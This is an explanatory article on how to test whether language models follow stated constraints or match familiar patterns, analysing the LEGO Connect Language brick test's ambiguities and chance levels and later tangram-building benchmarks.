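# Testing Whether Language Models Follow Explicit Constraints or Match Patterns

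## Rule following, pattern matching and what a test can tell apart

A large language model is a computer program that responds to questions and instructions by continuing text. People use such models to write software, draw up timetables and design objects, all tasks in which the answer has to meet stated conditions. Some tests check little besides whether a model can meet such conditions. A tester gives the model a short, complete set of rules, for instance that the pieces of a construction must be connected and must not overlap, and asks it to build something that obeys them or to judge whether something does. A program marks the answers, so the score is rarely in dispute, but people disagree about whether it shows that the model works from the stated rules or that it produces what usually looks right.

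### How a model produces an answer

A model processes and produces text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

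*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Dividing the scores by a setting called temperature before this conversion controls how random the choice is. The probability of "cat" is about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.50 at a temperature of 2.

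This loop never changes earlier output. If the model writes a wrong digit in a list of coordinates, the digit stays, and the model generates everything after it with the error in place. It can write a correction, but only if the answer format leaves room for one.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, this text works as scratch paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a riddle about something dark that sits up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and distorts the clues to fit. A system with one lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and chooses the coffee bean. Models trained to write long chains of thought before answering are called reasoning models.

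### Specifications, checkers and two kinds of constraint

A constraint is a condition that an answer must meet, stated so that anyone can tell whether the answer meets it. A task's specification is its full set of constraints and definitions, and an answer is valid if it meets every constraint. A checker, also called a verifier or validator, is a program that determines whether an answer is valid.

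Take a specification for squares on a grid. Each square fills one cell. No two squares may occupy the same cell (non-overlap). All the squares must form one linked whole, where two squares are linked if they share an edge (connectivity). Here are two arrangements of the same six squares, differing only in where *d* sits:

```
   valid            not valid

  a b . .            a b . .
  . c d e            d c . e
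  . . . f            . . . f
```

Both arrangements meet the non-overlap constraint. A checker can confirm this by comparing the squares two at a time, fifteen pairs in all, because whether two squares overlap doesn't depend on any other square. Connectivity can't be checked one pair at a time. In the arrangement on the right, every square still touches a neighbour, but the squares form two connected components, groups whose squares are linked to each other and to nothing outside. One contains *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the other contains *e* and *f*. Moving *d* cut *a* off from *f*, though neither of them moved. To test connectivity, a checker marks one square, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, until it finds no new squares. If any square is still unmarked, the arrangement fails.

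In a building task the model must produce a valid object, and in a judging task it must say whether a given object is valid. Judging can be harder than building when the only constraint is connectivity. If the model places each new square against an earlier one, the object stays connected at every step, and the model never has to check the whole. To judge a finished object from an unordered list of coordinates, it has to trace the links between squares. The tasks also differ in chance level, the score that random or constant answers would get. If half the objects in a judging task are valid, answering "valid" every time scores 50%, whereas random answers in most building tasks score close to zero.

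### What each hypothesis predicts

Rule following means giving answers that depend on the stated rule, even when the rule or the case is unfamiliar. Pattern matching means giving answers based on their likeness to familiar examples, regardless of the rule. Long before language models, psychologists were asking whether people categorize things by a rule or by resemblance to remembered examples.

The most direct way to tell rule following from pattern matching is to remove familiar examples from the training data. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed a block of 441 neighbouring sums from a set of roughly 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They trained a small model, GPT-2, on the rest and tested it on the missing block. Accuracy fell sharply there, although the same model had reached 100% when the held-out sums were scattered at random. A model that had learned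 to add should have done equally well in both cases. This method requires control of the training data, which outsiders do not have for commercial models, so most testers instead vary the task in one of four main ways.

They can change the stated rule. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, describe a football shoot-out in which, in one version, a team scores by missing the net. The counting is as easy as before. A model that went on applying the ordinary rule would name the wrong winner every time except in a tie, and with five even-chance shots a side, ties make up about a quarter of matches. So pattern matching in its pure form predicts a score near 25%, well below what guessing would suggest to a casual reader, while rule following predicts no drop at all. (Over all the versions, the non-reasoning models averaged around 90% and the reasoning models 100%, too high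 for models that ignored the changes wholesale.)

Researchers can keep the rule the same and make the case unfamiliar, for example by moving the six squares to coordinates in the thousands. The procedure for checking the squares doesn't change, so a model that follows the rule should stay as accurate. If a model relies on similarity to familiar cases instead, its accuracy should fall as the cases become less similar.

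Researchers can make the object bigger, but both hypotheses predict that accuracy will decline, so a decline alone doesn't separate them well. Fifty squares make 1,225 pairs, and a rule follower that gets each pair right 99.9% of the time will get them all right only about 29% of the time. The shape of the decline is more informative. A rule follower's mistakes should accumulate smoothly with the number of steps, whereas a pattern matcher should do well up to familiar sizes and badly beyond them. A pattern matcher should also fail to keep the squares connected before it fails to keep them from overlapping, because a short stretch of a large object can look right when the whole is wrong.

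Finally, they can look at what happens around an error. The invalid arrangement above closely resembles the valid one, so a model that judges by resemblance should accept it. When a model builds an arrangement, the error may be its own. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) has models apply a rule over many rounds and scores them against the history they have produced, so an early mistake can change what the rule requires later. A model that follows the rule adapts to the mistake, whereas one that matches patterns continues with the usual sequence.

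| What the tester does | Rule following predicts | Pattern matching predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the stated rule | Answers change with the rule; accuracy holds | Answers fit the usual rule; accuracy falls where the two rules disagree |
| Gives an unfamiliar case of the same size | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls with distance from familiar cases |
| Makes the object larger | Gradual decline as slips add up | Sharp decline past familiar sizes, whole-object constraints first |
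| Plants an error, or waits for one | The judge rejects the object; the builder adapts | The judge passes a near copy; the builder carries on as usual |

The table leaves out correct answers to familiar cases because both hypotheses predict them. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, show how easily a test that looks demanding can also fail to separate the two hypotheses. Suppose a learner has seen a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and is then shown a new object, a green circle. A learner using the rule "green means dax" says dax. A learner going by resemblance also says dax, since the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. Adding a purple circle called a "fep" to the training examples lets the test tell the learners apart. The rule still gives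 dax, but resemblance no longer favours either label, because the green circle matches the dax in colour and the new fep in shape.

Large models also get right answers for unintended reasons. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. They asked for the rule as well as the answer. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the right colour, but its rule was about the second smallest of the rarest colour codes, which are numbers the designers had assigned arbitrarily. With the grids in text form, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's model o3 came with an unintended or plainly wrong rule, against about 7% for people (whose rules were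 often too vague to classify). These solvers had to infer the rule rather than obey a stated one, but in both kinds of task a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the solver used the intended rule.

### Four other explanations of a wrong answer

Wrong answers are more informative than right ones, but less informative than they seem. *BDH-CQ* (2026), an analysis of failures on similar grid puzzles, points out that a model that applies the correct rule incompletely produces the same output as one that fully applies a narrower rule. Four mundane explanations need to be ruled out before a failure is read as pattern matching.

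The specification may be incomplete. *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) gives the short form of its rule for toy bricks as "All pieces are connected to other pieces". This could mean that each piece touches some other piece or that all the pieces form one whole, and the right-hand arrangement above passes on one reading and fails on the other. The word "touching" also leaves open whether corners count. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics tests, counts a missing assumption as the test's error if the answer depends on it and the problem statement does not clearly imply it. That policy seems right here too. Such gaps can be hard to detect from a model's output. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) found that ambiguous programming tasks tend to produce code that runs without errors but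 does the wrong thing.

A model may fail a test because it misread the input. Until recently, models miscounted the letters *r* in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to their receiving the word as tokens rather than separate letters. Grids raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits picture puzzles into two stages, in which one model describes each picture separately in words and a second solves the puzzle using the descriptions. On one set of puzzles, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone and 82.5% when the stronger GPT-4o supplied the descriptions, close to GPT-4o's own score of 93%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from perception. The team also reviewed failures by hand and attributed about 80% to perception, but that figure is less reliable because they assigned each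 failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes first.

A model can, however, do better with a picture than with words or numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent playing interactive grid puzzles ran out of moves when it received the grid as raw integers, and did far better with a rendered picture. A tester who uses only one format cannot know whether the model would do better with the other.

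The third explanation is that the model slips during a long execution. The pair-counting example showed how a tiny error rate ruins a long job. If independent slips were the only cause of failure, the error rate on single steps would predict the rate of fully correct answers. *ArgGYM* (2026) tested this prediction on logic puzzles whose answers consist of many separate claims. In 45 of the 47 combinations of model setting and difficulty where a model solved any puzzles, it solved more than independent slips would predict, by a factor of up to 12.5. The errors were concentrated in particular puzzles. This is evidence that independent slips are not the full explanation, but it doesn't show whether those puzzles were harder or whether one error led to others.

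Last, the tester may have required an answer without letting the model write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this to asking a student to solve a problem mentally that the student could readily solve with pen and paper. They cite theoretical work showing that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems when it must answer directly. Tracing links from square to square is one such problem, and theorists have proved results about connectivity in particular. The same model can fail when allowed a little intermediate text and succeed when allowed more. A rigid format also lowers scores when the model doesn't produce a usable answer. In one group of *ArgGYM* tasks, 10.4% of the failed answers were unreadable, cut off or missing the answer section.

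### Competence and performance

These four explanations rest on the distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the terms for machines, defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it by freezing in the exam hall. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly warns against denying that a system has a capacity merely because it doesn't show it in a recognisably human way, and against inferring a capacity from a single success.

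Beger and colleagues found that o3's score overstated its grasp of the intended rules when the puzzles came as text, for the reason already given, and understated it when they came as pictures. Given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

With a long enough list of interfering factors, a defender can explain away any failure. Researchers should therefore test each explanation by removing the proposed factor and checking whether the score recovers. They can complete the specification, change the input format, shorten the task or allow a chain of thought. If the score does not recover, that factor does not explain the failure.

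The difference between rule following and pattern matching is also one of degree. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a continuum between the two, on which a learner's position depends on how many features of a case it uses. Hu and colleagues note that even column addition requires some memorised cases, such as 2 + 7 = 9. They count a method as rule-based if it needs a finite number of facts and a training set of reasonable size can cover them.

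People also fall somewhere between following rules and matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday puzzles to 142 people and 46 models. In one experiment, 79% of people who were told that coffee is on the table and that someone turns on the stove correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. The models' errors tended to resemble people's. In the models whose internals they could examine, the researchers found some components that responded to a puzzle's structure and others that responded to its content. Switching off the content components reduced the match with human answers more. The strongest models outscored people (DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% against 71%) and resembled them less, but the researchers could not inspect those models' internals in the same way.

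*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes this point further, arguing that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, then "do what the instruction says" is itself a pattern, and one that appears many times in a model's training data. Pattern matching would then predict everything that rule following predicts, so no test could tell them apart. The table's right-hand column is meaningful only if "pattern" means similarity to particular familiar objects and rules.

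## The LEGO Connect Language test: judging and building under two rules

If pattern matching means relying on likeness to familiar objects, a tester can make familiar objects less useful by inventing the notation the model has to read and write. Hora de Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, whose short rule for toy bricks was an earlier example of an ambiguous specification, did this with the LEGO Connect Language, a small language for describing brick constructions. It is part of ChildPlay, a suite of text games they published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The suite also includes noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Battleship and a game of spotting shapes in a grid of digits.

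The brick test has two constraints, connectivity and non-overlap, and includes a judging task and a building task. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The design is still worth examining because the test has several faults that change what the scores mean, even though its rules are simple enough to check by hand.

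### A checker for bricks four studs long

The language allows only the ordinary 2×4 brick, seen from the side. Each brick is 4 studs long and one layer high. A pair (x, y) gives its position, where x is the column of its leftmost studs and y is the layer, counting up from 0. A brick at x fills columns x to x + 3. The lists also give each brick a colour, which does not affect validity.

Two bricks have a column in common exactly when their x positions differ by less than 4. If they are also in the same layer, they overlap. If they are in neighbouring layers, the studs of the lower brick fit into the upper one and the two join. In symbols:

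- overlap: y₁ = y₂ and |x₁ − x₂| < 4
- join: |y₁ − y₂| = 1 and |x₁ − x₂| < 4

With these two tests, a checker can treat bricks as it treated the grid squares earlier. It can compare every pair for overlap, then follow the joins from one brick to see whether they lead to all the others. A program can also run this kind of check during building. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable LEGO® Designs from Text*, Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) do this, removing bad bricks as the model builds.

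Here are two of the paper's own examples, with one letter for each stud:

```
 {(0,0), (4,0), (8,0)}          {(0,0), (4,0), (2,1)}

                                 layer 1   . . C C C C . .
 layer 0   A A A A B B B B C C C C
                                 layer 0   A A A A B B B B
```

In the first, the x positions differ by 4, 4 and 8, so nothing overlaps. But all three bricks are in layer 0, and a join needs two neighbouring layers. The bricks merely lie end to end, forming three connected components, and the construction is invalid. Hora de Carvalho and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since a row of three bricks is what most people would offer if asked for a line. (The makers of a newer brick test, BrickAGI, report the same fault in designs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose parts shared edges without interlocking.)

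In the second construction, bricks A and B again sit end to end without overlapping. Brick C is one layer up and its x position is 2 away from each of theirs, so it joins both. Starting from A, the checker reaches C and then B, so the construction is valid.

Hora de Carvalho and colleagues also count the solutions. They find 24 three-brick constructions in which one brick holds the other two, either both below it or both above it. The count can be reproduced by placing the holding brick at x = 0. Each of the other two must be from −3 to 3 to connect to it, and they must be at least 4 apart to avoid overlapping. If the left one is at −3, the right one can be at 1, 2 or 3. If the left one is at −2, the right one can be at 2 or 3, and if the left one is at −1, the right one must be at 3. That makes six arrangements with the pair above the holding brick and six with the pair below it, or twelve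 in total.

The paper's formula is 2s(s − 1) for a brick with s studs along its length, which gives 24 for s = 4. The reasoning above gives s(s − 1)/2 arrangements on each side, or s(s − 1) in all, which is half the paper's figure. The paper's figure is twice as large because the formula counts ordered pairs, so "first brick on the left, second on the right" and the reverse are different solutions. That is reasonable if the bricks have different colours, but it doubles the number of shapes.

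The 24 also leave out every construction with three layers, including the three-brick tower that the paper gives as a simple valid example. In a three-layer construction, the lower and upper bricks can each sit at any of seven offsets from the middle one, which adds 49 shapes. Three identical bricks therefore have 61 valid arrangements altogether, not counting shifts of the whole construction.

### The two tasks and the scores

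The judging prompt explains the list format and defines a structure as valid if "all Lego pieces are connected but not overlapping". It also specifies that bricks connect through interlocking pegs, that touching sides is not enough, and that two bricks overlap when they have the same y-coordinate and their lengths cover some of the same x-coordinates. The model must reply "valid" or "invalid" without justifying its answer. The building prompt repeats these rules and requests a valid structure with a given number of bricks, written as a list with no other text. Neither prompt includes a solved example.

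For the judging task, a program generated 800 constructions, half of them valid. For the building task, each model produced 100 three-brick constructions at each of four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5), and the program checked them.

| Model | Best judging score | Best building score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 36% |

The judging scores are less precise than the figure of 800 judgements implies. The paper's standard errors are close to 5 percentage points, which fits about 100 judgements for each model and temperature. With 800, they would be under 2 points. The 800 is most likely a total, since the first version of the test had two models, four temperatures and 100 judgements for each combination. With 100 judgements, a score of 51% is indistinguishable from 50%, but GPT-4o's 75% is clearly higher.

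The building figures are not fully consistent. An earlier version of the paper reports 16 valid constructions among GPT-4's 400 and none from GPT-3.5. In the revised version, GPT-4's best score of 2% would allow at most eight, and GPT-3.5 has at least one. The revised paper also shows a GPT-4o construction at temperature 0 with a caption calling it valid, although the results give GPT-4o a score of 0% at that temperature. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding that two models almost never built anything valid and another did so about a third of the time at best, but they do suggest caution about differences of a percentage point or two.

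### Trials with shapes

Outside the scored test, Hora de Carvalho and colleagues asked models to build a tower of three bricks, a triangle of five, and a humanoid figure of six. They then asked for the figure again, with the hint to imagine it as Bart Simpson, with a yellow head and arms, a red torso and blue legs. These trials are anecdotal, and the paper presents them as illustrations, not as proof of anything about capacity. But they have an advantage over the scored test in that the models received the definition of the language along with the request.

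Some answers put several pieces in the same place. A wrong assumption about brick size can hardly explain this error when the model has been given the definition. In another case, a model described a correct plan in words but then wrote coordinates that did not match it. The model had evidently worked out an arrangement, so the error arose somewhere in converting the plan to coordinates. A test that scores only the coordinates would record the same failure for this model as for one with no plan.

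The triangle is harder to interpret. Hora de Carvalho and colleagues treat a triangle of five bricks as impossible, and no model said that it was. If each row of a solid triangle has one brick fewer than the row below, the possible totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and five is indeed not among them. But nobody told the models that the triangle had to be solid. Take the six-brick triangle and leave out the middle brick of the bottom row:

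```
 layer 2   . . . . E E E E . . . .
 layer 1   . . C C C C D D D D . .
 layer 0   A A A A . . . . B B B B
```

This is {(0,0), (8,0), (2,1), (6,1), (4,2)}, and it passes the checker. A joins C, B joins D, and E joins C and D. The base has a gap, so people could disagree about whether the shape counts as a triangle, but a model that accepted the request was not necessarily overlooking a contradiction. A better test of whether models notice impossible requests would ask for something the two constraints themselves rule out, such as a valid construction of three bricks all in layer 0.

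### The missing brick length

Neither scored prompt specifies the length of a brick. The paper's formal definition fixes it at 4 studs, but the models did not receive that definition in the scored test. The overlap rule in the prompt refers to "any part of their length", so it can't be applied without this number. The prompts also don't state that y is the layer number, although a reader could infer this from the mention of interlocking pegs.

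The omission matters because the length can decide whether a construction is valid. The table shows five constructions under three different lengths.

| Construction | 2 studs | 4 studs | 6 studs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {(0,0), (4,0), (8,0)} | Invalid: nothing joins | Invalid: nothing joins | Invalid: overlaps |
| {(0,0), (4,0), (2,1)} | Invalid: nothing joins | Valid | Invalid: overlap |
| {(0,0), (−2,1), (4,1)} | Invalid: nothing joins | Invalid: one brick loose | Valid |
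| {(1,1), (2,1), (3,1)} | Invalid: overlaps | Invalid: overlaps | Invalid: overlap |
| {(0,0), (0,1), (0,2)} | Valid | Valid | Valid |

A model that assumed 2-stud bricks and applied the rules perfectly would reject the second construction, and the checker would mark its answer wrong. LEGO makes bricks of many lengths. *LEGO Connect Language (LCL)* (2023), the lead author's original proposal for the language, specified the size by naming a catalogue part in each instruction, such as part 3001, the 2×4 brick. The later version gives only coordinates and colours, so it no longer specifies a brick's size.

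Even a model that guessed a brick is 4 studs long would face a smaller ambiguity. If one brick runs from x = 0 to x = 4, the next starts at x = 4, so the two share that coordinate. A literal reader of the overlap rule could reject any two bricks that lie end to end, including the bottom row of the paper's own valid example. Counting columns of studs, as the checker above does, avoids this, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

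The third and fourth rows of the table come from the paper too. It lists {(0,0), (−2,1), (4,1)} as valid, but with 4-stud bricks it is not:

```
 layer 1   B B B B . . C C C C
 layer 0   . . A A A A . . . .
```

Brick C starts one column past the end of A, so it touches A only at a corner and joins nothing. Its position is probably a slip for (2,1), which works and appears in the paper's neighbouring example. The fourth construction, (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), is the main text's example of the data used in the tasks. Its bricks are in the same layer, one column apart, so each overlaps most of the next. Half the judging items were meant to be invalid, and this might be one of them, but the text doesn't label it and a reader would naturally take it for an ordinary construction. The prompts given to the models contained neither example, because they used placeholders instead of numbers. The slips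 matter mainly because they show that even the people who wrote the rules could easily misapply them without running a checker.

### One construction or two towers

The connectivity constraint is ambiguous in its short form, as noted earlier, and the formal definition doesn't help: it requires only that every piece connect to at least one other piece. Now consider four bricks at (0,0), (0,1), (10,0) and (10,1):

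```
 layer 1   B B B B . . . . . . D D D D
 layer 0   A A A A . . . . . . C C C C
```

No bricks overlap. A and B are joined, and so are C and D, so every brick connects to at least one other. This makes the construction valid under the literal definition, even though it consists of two separate towers. The first version of *Show, Don't Tell* (Hora de Carvalho, Pollice and Knap, 2024) had a stricter definition, which required the whole assembly to be connected, with no floating pieces. The two towers would be invalid under that definition. The prompts' phrase "all Lego pieces are connected" fits either definition.

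A model that only checked whether each brick had a neighbour would be right under one definition and wrong under the other. This difference cannot have affected the building scores, because the models built with three bricks, and two separate groups in which every brick has a partner need at least four. In the judging task, it matters only for constructions of four or more bricks, and only if the checker and the model applied different definitions. The paper's description of the released code doesn't show which definition the checker used. It describes the method `is_valid_construct` only as checking the validity of a construct. Another method assembles the valid items by adding bricks at valid positions, which would normally yield one connected whole.

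The formal definition also requires a construction to begin with a brick at (0,0) and the list to complete each layer before starting the next, but the prompts omit both conditions. If the checker enforced them, it could reject a tower that follows the prompt because it starts at (1,1) or lists its bricks in the wrong order. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the model exactly the conditions that the checker applies.

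### What random and constant answers would score

In the judging task, always giving the same answer scores exactly 50%, while random guessing gives scores that vary around 50%. With 100 judgements at each of four temperatures, a guesser's best score should be around 55%. GPT-3.5's best was 50%, and a guesser would score 50% or lower at all four temperatures only about one time in twelve. This is weak evidence that the model is biased towards one of the two answers. A tester could check by comparing how often the model labels valid constructions "valid" with how often it labels invalid ones "valid". If the two rates are the same, the model's answers carry no information about validity, whatever the cause.

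GPT-4o might have scored 75% by handling the pairwise rule well and the whole-object rule not at all, or by being moderately good at both. A judge that checks for overlap but ignores connectivity accepts every valid construction and every invalid one whose only fault is a loose brick. If half the invalid constructions contain an overlap, this judge scores 75% on a balanced set. That proportion is realistic. Among all ways of placing three bricks with x from 0 to 9 and y from 0 to 2, about 55% of the invalid ones contain an overlap, so the judge would score about 78%. The actual invalid items may have had a different mix.

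For the building task, the paper gives no chance level. It is tempting to assume that it is near zero, but with so few bricks it isn't. Start with two bricks, placed at random with x from 0 to 9 and y from 0 to 2. They form a valid construction if they join. Of the 100 possible pairs of x positions, 58 differ by less than 4. Of the nine pairs of layers, four differ by exactly 1. The chance of a valid construction is therefore

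0.58 × 4/9 ≈ 0.26.

Three bricks can be placed in 30³ = 27,000 ways. Of these, 2,868 (about 11%) are valid, 2,100 with one brick in each layer and 768 with two bricks in one layer. The percentages depend on the region allowed for the positions. If x can run from 0 to 19, the two-brick figure falls from 26% to 14%. But a region about ten studs wide and three layers high seems fair for putting together three 4-stud bricks.

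GPT-4o's 36% is about three times what random placement would achieve, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 1% and 2%, did considerably worse than random placement. Scores this far below chance usually mean that the model consistently does something that breaks the rules. Listing all the bricks in one layer would break them, for example, because bricks in the same layer never join.

A consistent habit can also inflate the model's score. Every building attempt used the same request, so a program that always printed the tower {(0,0), (0,1), (0,2)} would score 100% without reading the rules. According to the paper, GPT-4 generated only one type of valid output, so even its successes may represent a single remembered shape. When the request is fixed, a constant answer scores either 0% or 100%, and the percentage measures how often the model's random choices produce a valid shape.

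At temperature 0, the output has almost no randomness, so a hundred identically worded requests should return nearly the same list each time. GPT-4o's score of 0% at that setting is therefore little more evidence than one failed answer. The paper's error bars assume independent trials, and their formula, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, gives an error of zero for a score of 0%, which makes the least informative result look the most certain. Varying the request, for example by asking for different numbers of bricks or fixing the position of the first one, would have made the repeats more informative.

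### What the results support

Hora de Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the failures point to severe problems in following rules, and that the fluent output of models like GPT-4 is more likely to come from "advanced pattern imitation" than from a mastery of reasoning. They also argue that models should not be trusted to reason accurately in ordinary applications if they cannot do so on novel data.

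Part of this holds despite the test's faults. The tower in the last row of the table is valid for every brick length, so a builder who didn't know the length could still have met both rules by stacking. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost never produced any valid construction. Whatever the reason, these models could not be relied on to write a correct list of three bricks straight away, so the practical warning was sound for them.

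The judging results are much weaker evidence because the right answer can depend on a length that the prompt omitted. A wrong answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 might therefore reflect a different assumption about the bricks. GPT-4o's higher score under the same prompt shows that a model could do better than chance without the length, but not how much better it would have done with it.

The brick test is weak evidence for pattern imitation specifically, in both tasks. The models had to answer without intermediate text, which is one of the ordinary causes of failure described earlier, and the paper proposes chain-of-thought prompting as future work. The single pass-or-fail score also doesn't show which rule a construction broke. A pattern matcher should break the connectivity rule before the non-overlap rule, so counting the loose bricks and overlapping pairs in the failed constructions would have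 been more useful than the total. Hora de Carvalho and colleagues make a related suggestion that the brick task might benefit from a continuous measure.

Their board games offer better evidence for a habit overriding a rule. An illegal move lost the game immediately. In noughts and crosses, GPT-3.5 tended to play in the middle row even when the square was taken, and in Connect Four the GPT models often dropped a piece in the middle column after it had filled up. Playing towards the middle is standard advice in both games, and the models could give such advice when asked. The pattern-matching hypothesis predicts that they would keep doing so even when the rules forbid it. However, misreading the board would produce the same moves, and the researchers suspect that drawing the boards in text characters may not suit the models.

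The paper's treatment of success is also a problem. GPT-4 identified about 80% of the shapes hidden in grids of digits, far more than GPT-3.5. Hora de Carvalho and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data probably included similar examples and that it was recalling the answers. They may be right, but if a good score counts as evidence of memory and a bad one as evidence of a lack of reasoning, no result could have counted in the models' favour. Contamination has to be tested separately, for example by comparing scores on common shapes with scores on newly invented ones.

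A more decisive version of the brick test would state the brick length, require all the bricks to form one connected whole, and ask models to judge pairs of nearly identical constructions. For example, the top brick in the valid arrangement {(0,0), (4,0), (2,1)} could be moved to the right. At (3,1) it still joins both lower bricks, but at (4,1) it sits entirely on the second and no longer reaches the first. A model that applies the rule should change its answer only between (3,1) and (4,1), where a model that goes by general appearance has little reason to change it.

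## Later building tests, with and without a checker

The three-brick test gave each construction a single pass or fail, so it couldn't show which rule the model had broken. Newer building tests score the rules separately, and some also score how closely the object resembles the one requested. The extra score helps because a model that relies on appearance should do well on resemblance and badly on the rules. In some tests the model writes its answer unaided, while in others it can run programs, including a checker that reports faults before the model submits its answer.

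### Seven rigid pieces and an outline

A tangram has seven flat pieces (five triangles, a square and a parallelogram), and the puzzle is to fill a given outline with them. *TangramPuzzle* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 668 of these puzzles. The model receives a picture of the outline, the coordinates of the outline's corners, and the corners of each piece in its starting position. It replies with the final corners of all seven pieces. Under the rules in the prompt, the pieces keep their shape and size, don't overlap, leave no gaps, and together match the outline exactly. The prompt also asks the model to reason step by step before answering, so a lack of room for intermediate text can't explain errors here, though it might in the three-brick test.

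The checker first tests whether it can read the answer. It then compares each piece's area, perimeter and corner-to-corner distances with the original to detect any piece the model has stretched or bent. It also looks for overlapping pieces and pieces that don't form one connected whole, both of which Liu and colleagues count as physical errors.

Likeness to the outline has its own score, intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that two shapes share, divided by the total area that they cover between them:

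IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If a 4 × 4 square slides one column to the right, its old and new positions share 12 cells and together cover 20, so the IoU is 60%. Identical shapes score 100%, and shapes that don't overlap score 0%.

| Solver | Answers with deformed pieces | Answers with physical errors | Average likeness (IoU) | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 93% | 58% | 0% |
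| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 66% | 86% | 22% |
| Three human experts | Rare | Rare | Not measured | 73% |

GPT-5.2's physical errors (92.81%) and unreadable answers (7.19%) add up to 100%, so it seems to have broken the non-overlap or connectivity rule in every answer the checker could read.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models prioritize matching the outline over obeying the geometry. In one puzzle with a U-shaped outline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stretched two triangles to reach the edges, while GPT-5.2 used an extra square and left out the parallelogram. The seven pieces have the same total area as the outline, so if rigid pieces overlap, some of the outline must stay bare. Overlapping pieces can therefore match the outline perfectly only if some are deformed.

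The description fits Gemini 3 Pro best. It obeyed all the rules in 22.6% of its answers and solved 21.6% of the puzzles, so its failures almost always broke a rule, but they still looked close to the target outline. If each solved puzzle counts as 100% likeness, its failures averaged about 82%. Experts who rated the answers by eye gave Gemini 3 Pro's 4.3 out of 5 for likeness and GPT-5.2's 1.4. A square moved sideways by about a quarter of its width scores an IoU of 58%, but with seven pieces out of place, the result is apparently not convincing at all. It would be more accurate to say that GPT-5.2's answers failed both to follow the rules and to resemble the target.

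The human experts solved 72%, 100% and 46% of their puzzles and took nearly seven minutes over each. When they failed, they usually left the puzzle unsolved instead of handing in something illegal. This contrasts with the models, but some of the difference may come from the set-up. The prompt gave the models no option to answer "no solution found". Liu and colleagues report only that the experts worked under the same conditions as the models. If the experts dragged pieces around a screen, as the people who prepared the puzzles did, they couldn't have deformed a piece.

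### Overlaps, gaps and a simpler answer format

Liu and colleagues report the two kinds of physical error separately in an appendix. Most of the models left pieces disconnected more often than they overlapped them, as the pattern-matching hypothesis predicts. Gemini 3 Pro left pieces disconnected in 63% of its answers and overlapped them in 29%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are 91% and 70%. GPT-5.2 made both errors at about the same rate (83% and 82%).

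This is weaker support for the prediction than it looks. On a grid, squares either share an edge or they don't, but tangram pieces can sit anywhere in the plane, so two edges that should meet must have exactly matching coordinates. A small error produces an overlap or a gap, depending on its direction. Gemini's failed answers still covered most of the outline, so many of its disconnected pieces must have been near their proper places. A narrow gap between two neighbouring pieces is as local a mistake as an overlap, so it doesn't show that the model lost track of the whole.

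The need for exact contact also makes this test much harder to pass by luck than the three-brick one. Random placement solved about one in nine of the brick constructions but would essentially never solve a tangram.

Liu and colleagues then tried several changes to the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate slightly, to 25%. More detailed instructions for reasoning lowered it to 20%, and removing the picture lowered it to 12%. GPT-5.2 solved nothing under any of these conditions.

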